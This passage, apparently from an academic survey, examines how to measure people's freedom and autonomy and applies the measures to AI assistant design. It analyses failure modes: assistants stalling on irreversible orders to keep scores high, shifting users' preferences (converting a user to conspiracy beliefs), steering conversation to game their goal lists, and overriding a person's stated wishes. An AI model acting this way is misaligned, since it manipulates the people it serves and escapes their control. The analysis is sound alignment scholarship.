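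The example seems absurd partly because of how it counts restrictions. A red light delays a driver for a minute, but the ban closed off public worship completely, so the lights would barely affect a measure like reachability. Albania's government also stopped people from travelling abroad and publishing what they liked, which a full count would include. But Taylor could instead compare a ban on worship with a permanent ban on left turns at a thousand junctions. Even if the ban on left turns restricted more acts, most people would find the ban on worship much worse.

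Carter can accept that it is worse. He thinks both kinds of value matter, and that it can be useful to measure how valuable someone's options are. But he objects to presenting the result as a measure of how free they are. Matthew Kramer, another philosopher, combines the two by multiplying the physical extent of what someone can do by weights for importance. Carter replies that the weights still come from the value of being free to do particular things.

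*The importance of liberty is not in its value* goes further than Taylor and denies that freedom adds any value of its own. It treats freedom as a condition that lets actions have value. For example, a marriage that two people freely choose may be very valuable, and the same marriage may lose its value if their families force them into it. On this view, all the value belongs to the marriage.

This explains why coercion is bad without giving value to every extra option. It also suggests a different measure, because if a choice needs only one or two decent alternatives to count as free, a designer should make sure that people have those, and adding more would achieve little. *Measuring freedom, and its value* points out that if freedom also has value in itself, more of it is always better, other things being equal. The argument about refusals only weakly favours the view that freedom has value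 in itself, because being able to refuse a twentieth brand of washing powder hardly seems to give someone more control over their life.

### Changing only the evaluator's mind

Even if Carter is right about weighting goals by their worth, goal weights can come from other sources. One way to test whether a source depends on a judgement about the person's good is to imagine that only the evaluator's view of the good changes. Suppose a designer used to think gambling was harmless fun and now thinks it makes people's lives worse, while just as many people want to gamble as before. The table shows what happens to the weight on gambling under four sources of goal weights.

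| Source of the weights | Does the weight on gambling change? | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal on the list counts equally | No, unless the designer also changes the list | A different rule for making the list |
| How common the goal is | No | New data about what people want |
| What a reasonable person might want | It depends on what "reasonable" means | New data, or an argument about what is worth wanting |
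| What is good for this person | Yes | A different view of the person's good |

### Equal weights

Individual power gives every listed goal the same weight, but a designer can still favour some activities over others by changing the list. Replacing "exercise" with "running", "swimming" and "cycling" triples the number of goals that a sports centre can satisfy. Removing gambling lowers its weight to 0, even though the goals still on the list count equally.

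Heitzig and Potham restrict the list of goals slightly by requiring every possible state to satisfy at least one goal, which they describe as a very weak form of neutrality between goals. A designer who disliked gambling could meet this requirement by grouping the casino with the cinema, the pub and everything else left off the list under a single goal called "some other kind of evening". Closing the casino would then not lower the person's measured autonomy as long as one of the others stayed open.

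Giving every goal on a list equal weight is independent of the designer's view of the good only if the designer also makes the list without considering which goals are good. The random auxiliary rewards in attainable utility preservation meet this condition, because a designer who stopped caring about vases would have no reason to generate different random numbers. The SafeLife experiment also meets it, because a neural network produced the only auxiliary reward and nobody chose what it represented.

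Random rewards still depend on how the designer describes the world. If the description records every card on every table in the casino, many more random rewards will depend on what happens there than if it records only whether the casino is open. Random rewards also have little to do with what people want. A random ranking is as likely to put an arrangement of ornaments at the top as a visit to a friend, which is why the shelf came first when every ranking was equally likely. To avoid giving ornaments this much weight without judging the goals themselves, a designer needs information about what people want.

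### Common goals

The obvious way to get that information is to ask people. Suppose 1,000 people say what they would do with a free day, and 500 choose rest, 300 a visit, 150 work, 49 gambling and 1 arranging a shelf. If these shares are used as weights, losing the chance to gamble lowers the score by 0.049, and losing the chance to arrange the shelf lowers it by 0.001. The designer's change of mind about gambling does not affect these weights, because they come from the survey answers.

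However, how often people do something is a poor guide to how much it matters to them. In Taylor's example, weighting by frequency favours the traffic lights. If 900 people drive through a junction and 50 go to a place of worship, the junction gets 18 times the weight. A survey could also ask how much people would mind losing each option. If each driver rates a closure at 1 point and each worshipper rates a ban at 100, the totals are 900 and 5,000, so worship gets more weight. These ratings reflect importance and still come from the people whose options are at stake, but someone has to decide how to compare one person's 100 points with another's.

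A survey also gives little protection to people with unusual goals, such as the one person in 1,000 who wants to arrange a shelf. Nobody has judged that person's goal to be bad, but it makes little practical difference to them whether an assistant ignores it because it is rare or because someone disapproves of it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest getting the list of goals from language models, which have learned from large amounts of text what people generally want. They expect this to require mostly statistical data and no information about any particular person's possible goals. They also hope it will reduce the risk of getting people's goals wrong. In their basic formula, how common a goal is could affect whether it is listed, but not how much it counts. That would help the person with the shelf if the model lists their goal.

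A list from a language model would mostly pass the test if the model only reproduced patterns in what people write. But people write more about weddings than about naps, and some goals have many more names than others. Developers also train their models further to give answers they consider helpful and harmless. If a company disapproves of gambling, its model might leave gambling off a list of things to do with a free evening. The weights could then reflect the company's view of the good even though the assistant's designer never expressed one. Comparing the model's list with surveys would help show whether this had happened.

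### Reasonable preferences

Economists have also tried measuring freedom by the preferences a reasonable person might have, whether or not the person choosing has them. Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, and Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, both took this approach. One version counts an option only if some reasonable preference would rank it first on the menu. Adding "stand in the rain for eight hours" to a choice between a visit and work would then add no freedom, but adding rest would.

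Counting the goals a reasonable person could have has a clear advantage over forecasting what someone will want. Even if Jill, a graduate, is certain to want engineering, a reasonable person could want to teach, so closing the teaching jobs reduces her freedom. This standard also protects uncommon goals better than a survey does, since a preference can be reasonable even if only one person in 1,000 has it.

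But "reasonable" can mean either that we can see why somebody might have a preference or that good reasons support it. A designer who now thinks gambling is harmful can still recognise that plenty of people enjoy it, so the weight on gambling stays the same under the first meaning. The weight may fall to 0 under the second, because the designer may say that good reasons do not support the preference.

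In *Measuring Opportunity* (1998), the economist Robert Sugden stays close to the first meaning. He holds that reason cannot criticise people's desires, and notes that people often lack stable or consistent preferences. He therefore proposes to measure a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general. But such a measure must still exclude some preferences, because if any preference could count, even one for standing in the rain, the result would be close to simple counting.

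### What is good for this person

Weights based on a view of the person's good fail the test by design. Mitelut and colleagues score each goal partly by its usefulness to the person's long-term well-being, so the designer's new opinion immediately lowers the score for gambling. Carter's charge fully applies here. The measure falls after the casino opens and the cinema closes because the evaluator thinks cinemas are better for people.

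Some theories of wellbeing would still give some weight to a bad option. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* examines an argument by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who connects wellbeing with whether people endorse what they are doing. She argues that the best way to promote endorsement is to let people reach valuable things and also let them pass up wellbeing. On this view, someone who stays in to read when they could have gone gambling may be more likely to endorse their evening than someone who had no alternative. The designer would then have a reason to keep the casino open despite disapproving of it. But a designer who dropped this theory of wellbeing would lose that reason and could close the casino.

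*Capability lists* are harder to classify. They name things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as staying healthy or taking part in the life of a community. *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire* (Sugden, 2006) contrasts two ways of valuing such opportunities. On Sugden's reading, Amartya Sen connects wellbeing with the freedom to choose what a person has reason to desire, and leaves democratic politics to judge what that is. John Stuart Mill values people's freedom to act on whatever desires they have, as long as resources were fairly distributed to begin with. Sugden sides with Mill, who saw no need for a collective judgement about what is ultimately valuable in life.

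If a democratic process makes the list, the public could alter it by changing its mind about gambling, but one designer could not. For someone in the minority, the list is still other people's judgement of what is worth having, but it is a public judgement that they can argue with and vote on, unlike a list inside a company's software. One reason not to rely on desires alone is that people who have never had an option may have stopped wanting it.

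Martha Nussbaum, who also works on capabilities, looks for values that people with very different reasonable outlooks could all endorse. This lowers the risk of imposing one group's values on another, but it probably works best for general goals like health. Heitzig and Potham note that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and that to use one, an AI system would need a deep understanding of what human situations mean. Their own measure is meant to need much less, but if a language model supplies the goals, that model needs some of this understanding.

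### Counting needs judgements too

Even a designer who counts options and ignores goals, which might seem safer, must first decide which options are different.

Pattanaik and Xu illustrated the problem in 1990 by comparing a choice between a blue car and a red car with a choice between a blue car and a train. If we simply count options, the two choices offer equal freedom, although the train seems to add more. Garnett uses fallibility to explain why. Suppose someone is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel, but is wrong. A train is better insurance against that mistake than a red car, because whatever is wrong with the blue car is probably wrong with the red one too.

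He explains other cases similarly. If a state allows only heterosexual marriage but offers licences in dozens of fonts, couples have many options, yet they cannot live in very different ways or learn from others who do. A fridge with 500 identical cans of Coke clearly offers more options than one with 50, but there is hardly any reason to prefer it. In such cases, non-specific value seems to come from the variety of the options, not their number.

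Variety, though, depends on which features we compare. The train is very different from the blue car to a commuter, but someone hiring a car for a wedding may care a great deal about its colour. Garnett takes another example from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker, who thought that a choice between being a baseball pitcher and a poet offers more freedom than one between being a pitcher and a shortstop, another baseball position. We agree because we group jobs by what people do in them. If we grouped them by first letter, pitcher and poet would belong together. That grouping is logically possible but useless for almost every practical purpose.

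Defining the states in an AI model raises the same problem, because the shelf has eight arrangements or one depending on how much detail the model includes.

Carter tries to avoid this by measuring the physical extent of what people can do. Garnett discusses an example from Carter's earlier work, in which someone who can choose from 21 brands of washing powder does not have three times as much freedom as someone who can choose from seven. One brand already lets a person wash their clothes, so a second mostly adds the ability to take a different box off the shelf.

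A physical measure might give the intuitive result for the free day without using goals. Moving ornaments a few centimetres is a small change, while going to a friend's house or to work puts the person somewhere else. But such a measure would undervalue choices that are physically small and personally important. Signing a marriage register, for example, makes less physical difference than shovelling snow. Garnett makes a related objection with two wine lists, one with fifty different wines and the other with fifty bottles of merlot. The first is clearly more varied, but drinking a bottle from either list has about the same physical effects.

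Kramer also found that Carter's formula counts combinations of actions that a person could perform together. The ability to wash clothes is therefore counted once with the first brand and again with the second, so the formula doesn't discount similar brands as Carter described. Carter responded that his formula was probably at fault. His wider view doesn't depend on it, but the episode shows how hard it is to make a count match common sense about variety without building in what people care about.

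### Sugden's objection to every measure

Sugden argues in *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003), as quoted by Garnett, that anyone who measures opportunity has to impose some structure on the options. Unless that structure is arbitrary, it must rest on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want. Original people want things that nobody expected, so measures of opportunity "are biased against individuality and originality".

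Suppose a musician wants to make music from the clicks of the seven switches in the hall with the switchboard. A list of goals that contains only the four rooms gives that goal no weight. Empowerment protects the switches if the model records their positions. But if the model doesn't record how they sound, a robot could replace them with silent ones without changing the score.

Physics too is only one way of describing the world. A biologist or an artist would divide up the same changes differently, and Sugden sees no neutral reason to prefer the physicist's way.

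Carter replies by separating three properties that a measure can have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Value-free | The definition contains no ethical terms. |
| Value-neutral | The measure does not imply that any one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others. This is a matter of degree, because the set can be larger or smaller. |
| Value-independent | People can justify the definition without appealing to any ethical considerations. |

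Carter thinks Sugden shows at most that no measure of freedom is value-independent. He accepts this, since his own reasons for measuring freedom are ethical. He needs a value-free definition, such as one in terms of physical movement. Similarly, the reasons for having a speed limit are ethical, but speed is defined only in terms of distance and time.

On these definitions, empowerment is value-free because its formula refers only to actions, states and probabilities. Weights from a survey can be neutral between people who approve of gambling and people who don't. Neither measure is value-independent, since anyone who proposes it has to explain why an assistant should protect what it measures. So a designer's ethical reasons for choosing a measure don't show that the measure contains a judgement about the person's good.

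Garnett thinks this reply slightly misses the point. He reads Sugden as arguing that our reasons for valuing individuality require a measure to be neutral between all possible values, including undiscovered ones, and that no measure could meet this standard. Garnett answers that people who value room for individuality have something fairly definite in mind, and can use their reasons for valuing it to decide what should count as an opportunity. They may disagree about which measure is best, but that disagreement doesn't settle whether a measure is possible.

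That seems enough to justify measuring freedom, but it does not remove the bias. The musician can accept that the designer had good reasons for recording only the switch positions and still lose the music. In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, Sugden (2010) concludes that we should stop relying on the contents of people's menus of options, because this misses the open-ended side of opportunity. He proposes a conception that doesn't require those options to be specified. An assistant that followed this advice might put less effort into scoring a person's options and more into making sure the person can object or ask for something new.

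### Specific value, variety and quantity

Garnett proposes an overall assessment that includes the three things the debate has been about, which are the specific value of a person's options, their variety and their number. Including variety guards against mistakes about which options are worthwhile, and including number guards against mistakes about which are really different. The more seriously we take the reasons for neutrality, the more variety and number should count. Garnett thinks the weights are not arbitrary, because philosophical argument about those reasons could in principle settle them. He leaves open how to calculate the three parts and combine them.

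A rough version for the free day can use measures we have already calculated. Suppose the assistant is certain that the person wants rest. Indirect utility can stand for specific value, individual power over the four goals for variety, and empowerment for quantity.

| Menu | Specific value | Variety | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: eight arrangements of the ornaments | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Two: visit, work or rest | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
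| Three: an especially comfortable rest | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If specific value has a weight of 1, the totals are:

| Weight on variety | Weight on quantity | Menu one | Menu two | Menu three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.58 | 1.50 |

With weights of 0.2, the choice between a visit, work and rest ranks first even though the assistant is certain the person wants rest. An assistance game would give this result only if the assistant thought the person valued choosing. With weights of 0.1, the comfortable rest ranks first. If quantity has a large weight and variety has none, the shelf ranks first again.

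Combining the measures also covers some of the gaps in each one. If an assistant makes it impossible to arrange the ornaments by height, neither specific value nor variety will change, but quantity will fall. But the designer must choose two more weights to combine measures that have different units. Doubling the value assigned to every option would halve the relative importance of variety and quantity, even if the person's situation stayed the same.

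### How much of the charge survives

Judgements about variety are usually less controversial than judgements about worth. Garnett gives the example of two people who disagree completely about abortion. They can still agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between a contraceptive and an abortion, though they disagree about which choice is more valuable. Similarly, someone who thinks gambling is a terrible way to spend an evening can agree that a casino differs more from a cinema than a second cinema does.

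He also imagines a dictator who allows only the options he considers valuable, and later decides to allow a wide range of others. The dictator still decides what counts as a wide range, but the citizens are almost certainly freer. An assistant's designer is in a similar position. Choosing broad categories such as work, friendship and rest involves value judgements, but it leaves people far more to decide for themselves than choosing which of the three is best for them would.

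So not every goal list depends on a theory of the good life. Carter's charge applies to weights based on what is good for the person, and to reasonable preferences if "reasonable" means worth having. It does not apply to survey weights or equal weights on a list that someone made without judging the goals, because those weights would stay the same if the designer's view of the good changed.

Any list of goals gives no weight to the loss of an option that affects none of them, so it cannot fully capture the value of having options as such. Weighting goals by survey raises a further problem for autonomy because it replaces the designer's judgement with other people's, and the options of a person with unusual goals may count for little under either.

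Designers can show where their weights come from by recording what would lead them to change each one. If new data about what people want would raise the weight on gambling, the weight describes people's goals. The designer is judging people's welfare if only an argument that gambling is good for them would raise it.

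## When goals change, are shaped by the assistant, or require giving options up

Even if we know where the goal weights come from, we still have to decide whether an assistant should always keep a person's options open. People often use their autonomy to close options, for example by marrying or choosing a career. They also change their minds, and sometimes other people or machines change their minds for them. In these cases a person can gain options while losing autonomy, or the reverse.

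### Commitments

The Lunar Lander copilot hovered when Du and colleagues gave it too large a bonus for the player's empowerment, probably because a spacecraft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that bigger decisions could create the same conflict between keeping options open and pursuing a goal that closes some of them. A couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but people don't want an assistant that prevents them from having children to preserve those options.

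A defender of empowerment can blame the copilot's short horizon. A real lander has limited fuel, so a pilot who keeps hovering will eventually crash, while one who lands may have years to explore. Over a long enough horizon, landing leaves more options open. But a long horizon causes problems in other cases. Savings keep options open until someone spends them, so an assistant that looked far enough ahead would rarely favor a purchase. A designer could shorten the horizon to match how much the person cares about the future, but the measure would then depend on what the person wants. Changing the horizon also doesn't help when a couple wants a child and parenthood closes more options than it opens, because empowerment has no term for what they want.

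Measures based on goals solve only part of the problem. Suppose Jill, the graduate who wants to be an engineer, can enter any of three careers but cannot switch later, and the list of goals contains only those careers. Ignoring delay, her individual power is 1.58 bits before she chooses and 0 afterwards, and her empowerment falls by the same amount. But a robot cannot keep her individual power high by never letting her choose. Her capability for each career is her chance of entering it if she tried, given what the robot does, so a robot that always blocked her would reduce all three capabilities to 0. For this reason, Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot would eventually obey an irreversible order.

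It might take its time, though. Heitzig and Potham point out that obeying such an order ends the person's power to change their mind, so delay preserves that power for longer. Their calculation of how often the robot would ask for confirmation assumes that it cares only about the person's power at the present moment. A robot that also cared about later moments would have a reason to stall. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the exponent $\zeta$ at 2, Jill's power while she waits is

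$$\log_2\left(3 \times 0.99^{2n}\right)$$

if she will start her career in $n$ steps. That is 1.29 bits when she has ten steps to go, and it drops to 0 once she starts. Each step of waiting therefore scores higher than any step of her working life, as long as the start is at most 54 steps away. A robot that counted all moments equally and could fix the date in advance would make her wait 54 steps, which is four and a half years if a step is a month.

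Individual power is a better measure when a commitment makes a difficult goal achievable. Suppose Jill has a 30% chance of succeeding in each of three careers without training, and a long course would raise her chance in one of them to 90% but rule out the other two. The sum of the squared probabilities rises from 0.27 to 0.81, so her power rises by 1.58 bits despite the lost options. But it would rise by the same amount if an assistant enrolled her in a course she did not want.

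An assistance game handles commitment more naturally, because an assistant that knows Jill wants to be an engineer has no reason to keep teaching open to her. But the assistant may also commit her without asking, as it did when it was confident that someone wanted a comfortable rest.

Heitzig and Potham mention a way to combine the two approaches. The assistant would help a person with their actual goal, but would avoid any action it expected to push long-term human power below its present level. This would protect people from an overconfident assistant, but it could also stop the assistant from helping someone take lifelong religious vows. A designer could instead compare each action with what would happen if the assistant did nothing, so that the assistant would have no reason to interfere with commitments people can make by themselves. But this rule would still get in the way of people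 who need the assistant's help, especially those who depend on it most. If someone needs the assistant to drive them to their wedding, for example, doing nothing would leave them single, so the drive would still count as closing their options.

### Binding oneself in advance

Sometimes people want fewer options because they do not trust themselves. Suppose someone recovering from an addiction asks an assistant to lock a drug away. Taking the drug is an option, so a simple count of options favours leaving it within reach.

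Defenders of empowerment reply that addiction itself takes away options. People can lose their health, job and friends to it, so locking the drug away may save far more options than it removes. But this reply needs a model of human error, because empowerment takes the maximum over every way a person could act, including leaving the drug alone. A person who can do eight things with the drug locked away can still do all eight when it is within reach, and can also take it, so empowerment rises from 3 bits to $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17.

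Even an assistant that understands the world better than a person does has reason to restrict that person's options only if the person might make a mistake. A parent who knows that falls are dangerous puts a gate at the top of the stairs because the child might go near the edge. If the parent knew that the child never would, there would be no reason to buy the gate.

Individual power includes that chance, because it depends on what the person would really do. Suppose the person has eight ordinary goals and a 95% chance of achieving whichever one they pursue, as long as they stay off the drug. After a relapse, the chance falls to 20%. If the drug is within reach, they have a 30% chance of relapsing, and taking it counts as a ninth goal they can certainly achieve.

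| | Chance of achieving each ordinary goal | Individual power ($\zeta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug locked away | 0.95 | 2.85 bits |
| Drug within reach | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725 | 2.38 bits |

The robot would lock the drug away here, as it would whenever the risk of relapse was above about 9%. This fits Heitzig and Potham's expectation that their robot would provide the means of self-harm only if it thought the person would most probably not use them.

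So the goal-based measure gives the right result, but its calculation doesn't depend on the person's request. Someone else with the same risk might tell the assistant to leave their cupboard alone, and it would lock their drug away too. Respecting autonomy means treating these two people differently, but a measure that depends only on their chances of success gives the same result for both.

A person's instructions can conflict over time, so an assistant cannot always simply follow them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. In a standard assistance game, the person's goal stays fixed, so the assistant would usually have to treat one of these requests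 as a mistake. But Alice may really have changed her mind. More evidence about what she wants now would not settle whether she had the authority to bind her later self when she made the first request.

She could avoid some of the difficulty by asking for a two-day delay instead of a refusal. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, this would lower her capability to get fast food only from 1 to 0.98, so even a measure of options would register little loss. The delay would help her resist a sudden craving without binding her forever, but it would be too short for someone whose cravings last for weeks, who would still have to decide how much authority to give their earlier self.

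### People who want only what they can have

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against defining freedom as the ability to do what one wants. Under that definition, people could become free by giving up their desires, and a master could free a slave by making him content with slavery.

Suppose a person can visit a friend, work or rest, and is equally likely to want any of the three. A master then forbids everything except work. After some years, the person wants only to work.

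| Measure | Before | Only work allowed | Only work allowed, and the person wants only work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value, weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Individual power over a fixed list of three goals | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An assistance game uses an average like the one in the first row, so an assistant in such a game would find nothing to fix. The same would happen with Heitzig and Potham's proposed compromise, in which a robot learns a person's goals from their behaviour and weights each capability by its estimates. The score would recover from 0.33 to 1 even though the master had given nothing back. Using a fixed list of goals or counting outcomes avoids this.

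Effective empowerment has a different weakness because it measures the influence that people actually use. If someone opens the door but the slave goes on working every day, his actions never vary and the measure stays at 0. An assistant that maximised it would therefore gain nothing by opening the door unless the slave then used it. An assistant that maximised individual power would have a reason to open the door, as long as the slave would go out if he wanted to. If he would not try because he believed the door was still locked, the assistant would also have a reason to tell him it was open.

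The list of goals must come from a source that is not affected by people adapting their goals to the options they have. In a country where women have never worked as engineers, a survey of women's goals might give engineering almost no weight. A list of what a reasonable person could want is less affected by this adaptation, but someone has to judge what is reasonable.

Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees took up Berlin's problem in 2007. They recognised that if freedom depends on preferences, people can increase their freedom by changing what they prefer, but they argued that ignoring preferences also has counterintuitive results. Some changes in preference are benign. A climber who loses the use of her legs might take up chess and come to love it. If we measure her freedom by a fixed list of goals that includes climbing, the injury is a loss that her love of chess never offsets. A defender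 of the fixed list can reply that she has still lost an option, and that her happiness belongs in a measure of welfare.

That is a good defence of the number, but it still leaves out how people came to have their goals. Imagine two people on an island with no boat. One moved there on purpose and spent years learning to want nothing beyond it. A captor raised the other to want the same things. All three views treat them alike because they have the same options and goals, even though only one chose this life.

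### Assistants that change what people want

An assistant rewarded for satisfying people has an incentive to do what the slave's master did. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to simplify those intentions, because simple goals are easier to predict and fulfil. This does not require the system to seek power, but it does require that some goals be more rewarding or easier to achieve than others, and that the system's recommendations affect how much people value them. In their simple simulations, an AI system could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulations show how this could happen, but not how likely it is in the real world.

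Their own measure of agency is meant to stop large gains on one goal from offsetting the loss of another. If a goal's score falls, they multiply its new score by a penalty factor. But suppose three goals score 1 each, and an action raises one to 3 and makes another impossible. If an impossible goal scores 0, the penalty leaves it at 0, so the total rises from 3 to 4 and the action looks like an improvement. Subtracting an amount that depends on the size of the loss would work better.

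Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system scores higher by changing what a user wants. The system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, so the first exposure counts as −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and he then values each further exposure at +100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction over time will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning only one step ahead prevents this, but it encourages clickbait, which gets people's attention now and loses their trust later.

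Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant whose user's preferences can change, and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The assistant gains by making the person easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Earlier objections to being influenced do not count at all |
| Their preferences at the start | The person may be unable to change their mind |
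| The preferences they would have had without the assistant | The assistant cannot help them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
| Their preferences at each moment, if the assistant leaves their development unchanged | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their preferences at the next step only | The assistant ignores later harm |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to judge which set is correct |
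| Every set they could come to have, none of which may fare worse than if the assistant did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable choice |

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences may not stop the assistant from changing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to dislike it.

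Empowerment and individual power with a fixed list measure options and do not depend on a person's current goal. This is an advantage because an assistant cannot raise either score just by making someone want something easier. But that independence also means neither score falls when an assistant changes what someone wants.

Such changes can happen even when nobody intends them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to support their thinking without recommending anything or promoting any values. The others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones.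 The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points, a small to medium effect, and it had almost disappeared by the next task.

This is good evidence that a conversation can briefly shift people's priorities, though the participants were advising strangers, not making decisions about their own lives. A brief shift could still matter if someone made an irreversible decision during the conversation. Participants' ratings of the AI did not predict how much their priorities shifted, so asking users whether they trust an assistant is unlikely to reveal its influence. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks.

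An assistant might also influence the list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises goal attainment can game the choice of its own goal family. Suppose a person can reliably achieve four of the ten goals on a list, which gives 2 bits of individual power, and the designer updates the list every year based on what users talk about. If the assistant steers conversation away from the six difficult goals and towards six easy ones, the next list may contain ten achievable goals and give 3.32 bits, even though the person's abilities haven't changed.

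Freezing the list of goals would prevent this, but it would leave out goals that people develop later, much as judging Alice by her initial preferences might stop her from changing her mind. Designers could update the list using only evidence that the assistant cannot affect, such as surveys of people who do not use it, but this gets harder as more people use such assistants. Making every possible state a goal would leave no list to manipulate, but it would bring back the problem of the ornaments on the shelf.

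### Who makes the choice

Changing what someone wants is only one way to interfere with their choice. Foster considers how Jill might have become a teacher although she would have preferred engineering. Society might have closed most other jobs to women, people in her village might have pressured her to adopt a local chief's preferences, or an official might have chosen for her. For simplicity, suppose there are three jobs and society leaves only teaching open.

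| What happens to Jill | Empowerment and individual power | Value in an assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Society leaves only teaching open | Both fall to 0 bits | Falls, because she wants engineering |
| Pressure makes her want to teach | No change | No change, because she can have what she now wants |
| An official makes her a teacher whatever she does | Both fall to 0 bits | Falls, because she wants engineering |

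Foster thinks a flawed process may change how we judge a result even if Jill gets the job she would have chosen freely. Measures of options are consistent with his view when society or the official leaves her with one job, since both scores would be 0 even if that job were engineering. An assistance game would show no loss in that case unless its reward function gave value to choosing. Neither approach detects the pressure from her village.

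A threat can also leave the number of a person's options unchanged. Suppose Jill can choose between engineering and teaching, and her father threatens to disown her if she chooses engineering. Before the threat, she could have had either job and stayed on good terms with him. Now she can stay on good terms with him only if she becomes a teacher. She still has two possible outcomes, so her empowerment is still 1 bit. Her individual power does not fall either if the list of goals contains engineering, teaching and staying on good terms with her father as separate goals, because she can still achieve any one of them. It falls only if the list also includes being an engineer who is on good terms with her father.

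Both scores can stay the same even when someone else makes the choice. Suppose an official secretly reads Jill's diary and gives her whichever of the three jobs she writes that she wants. Her individual power is still 1.58 bits, because if she wanted any of the jobs, she would get it. Her empowerment is the same, because what she writes determines her job. But she hasn't decided anything, and doesn't know that her diary affects which job she gets. An AI system that predicted people's wishes and acted on them in advance would put many people in a similar position. Mitelut and colleagues ask whether people would still have agency if machines pre-empted most of their actions.

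The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Measures of options cover the range best, though having many options may not be adequate. Raz's man in the pit can still choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, and empowerment counts these choices if the model includes them. Raz also imagined a woman on an island who must spend all her time escaping from a wild animal. She may have hundreds of places to run to, but her individual power would be low if the list of goals included ones such as building a house, because the animal would catch her if she tried.

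Individual power also covers some mental abilities, since a person who plans badly is less likely to achieve their goals, but it does not measure whether they have ever thought about which goals to pursue. Independence is even harder to capture, because a measure based only on what people can do from now on gives the same score to any two people with the same prospects, even if one of them got there by being manipulated for years.

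A designer could try to include the past by using goals that concern a whole course of events, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow. A list could then contain "become an engineer or a teacher without anyone manipulating me". Someone would still have to define manipulation, and whether the person could achieve the goal would depend mostly on that definition. If this were only one of ten goals the person could achieve, losing it would lower the measure by 0.15 bits, and an assistant could make up for that by helping them achieve some other goal.

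A designer would need a separate rule against manipulation to prevent that trade. Mitelut and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on how far an AI system may influence people's values. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that such a limit would have to cover systems that are not trying to persuade anyone.
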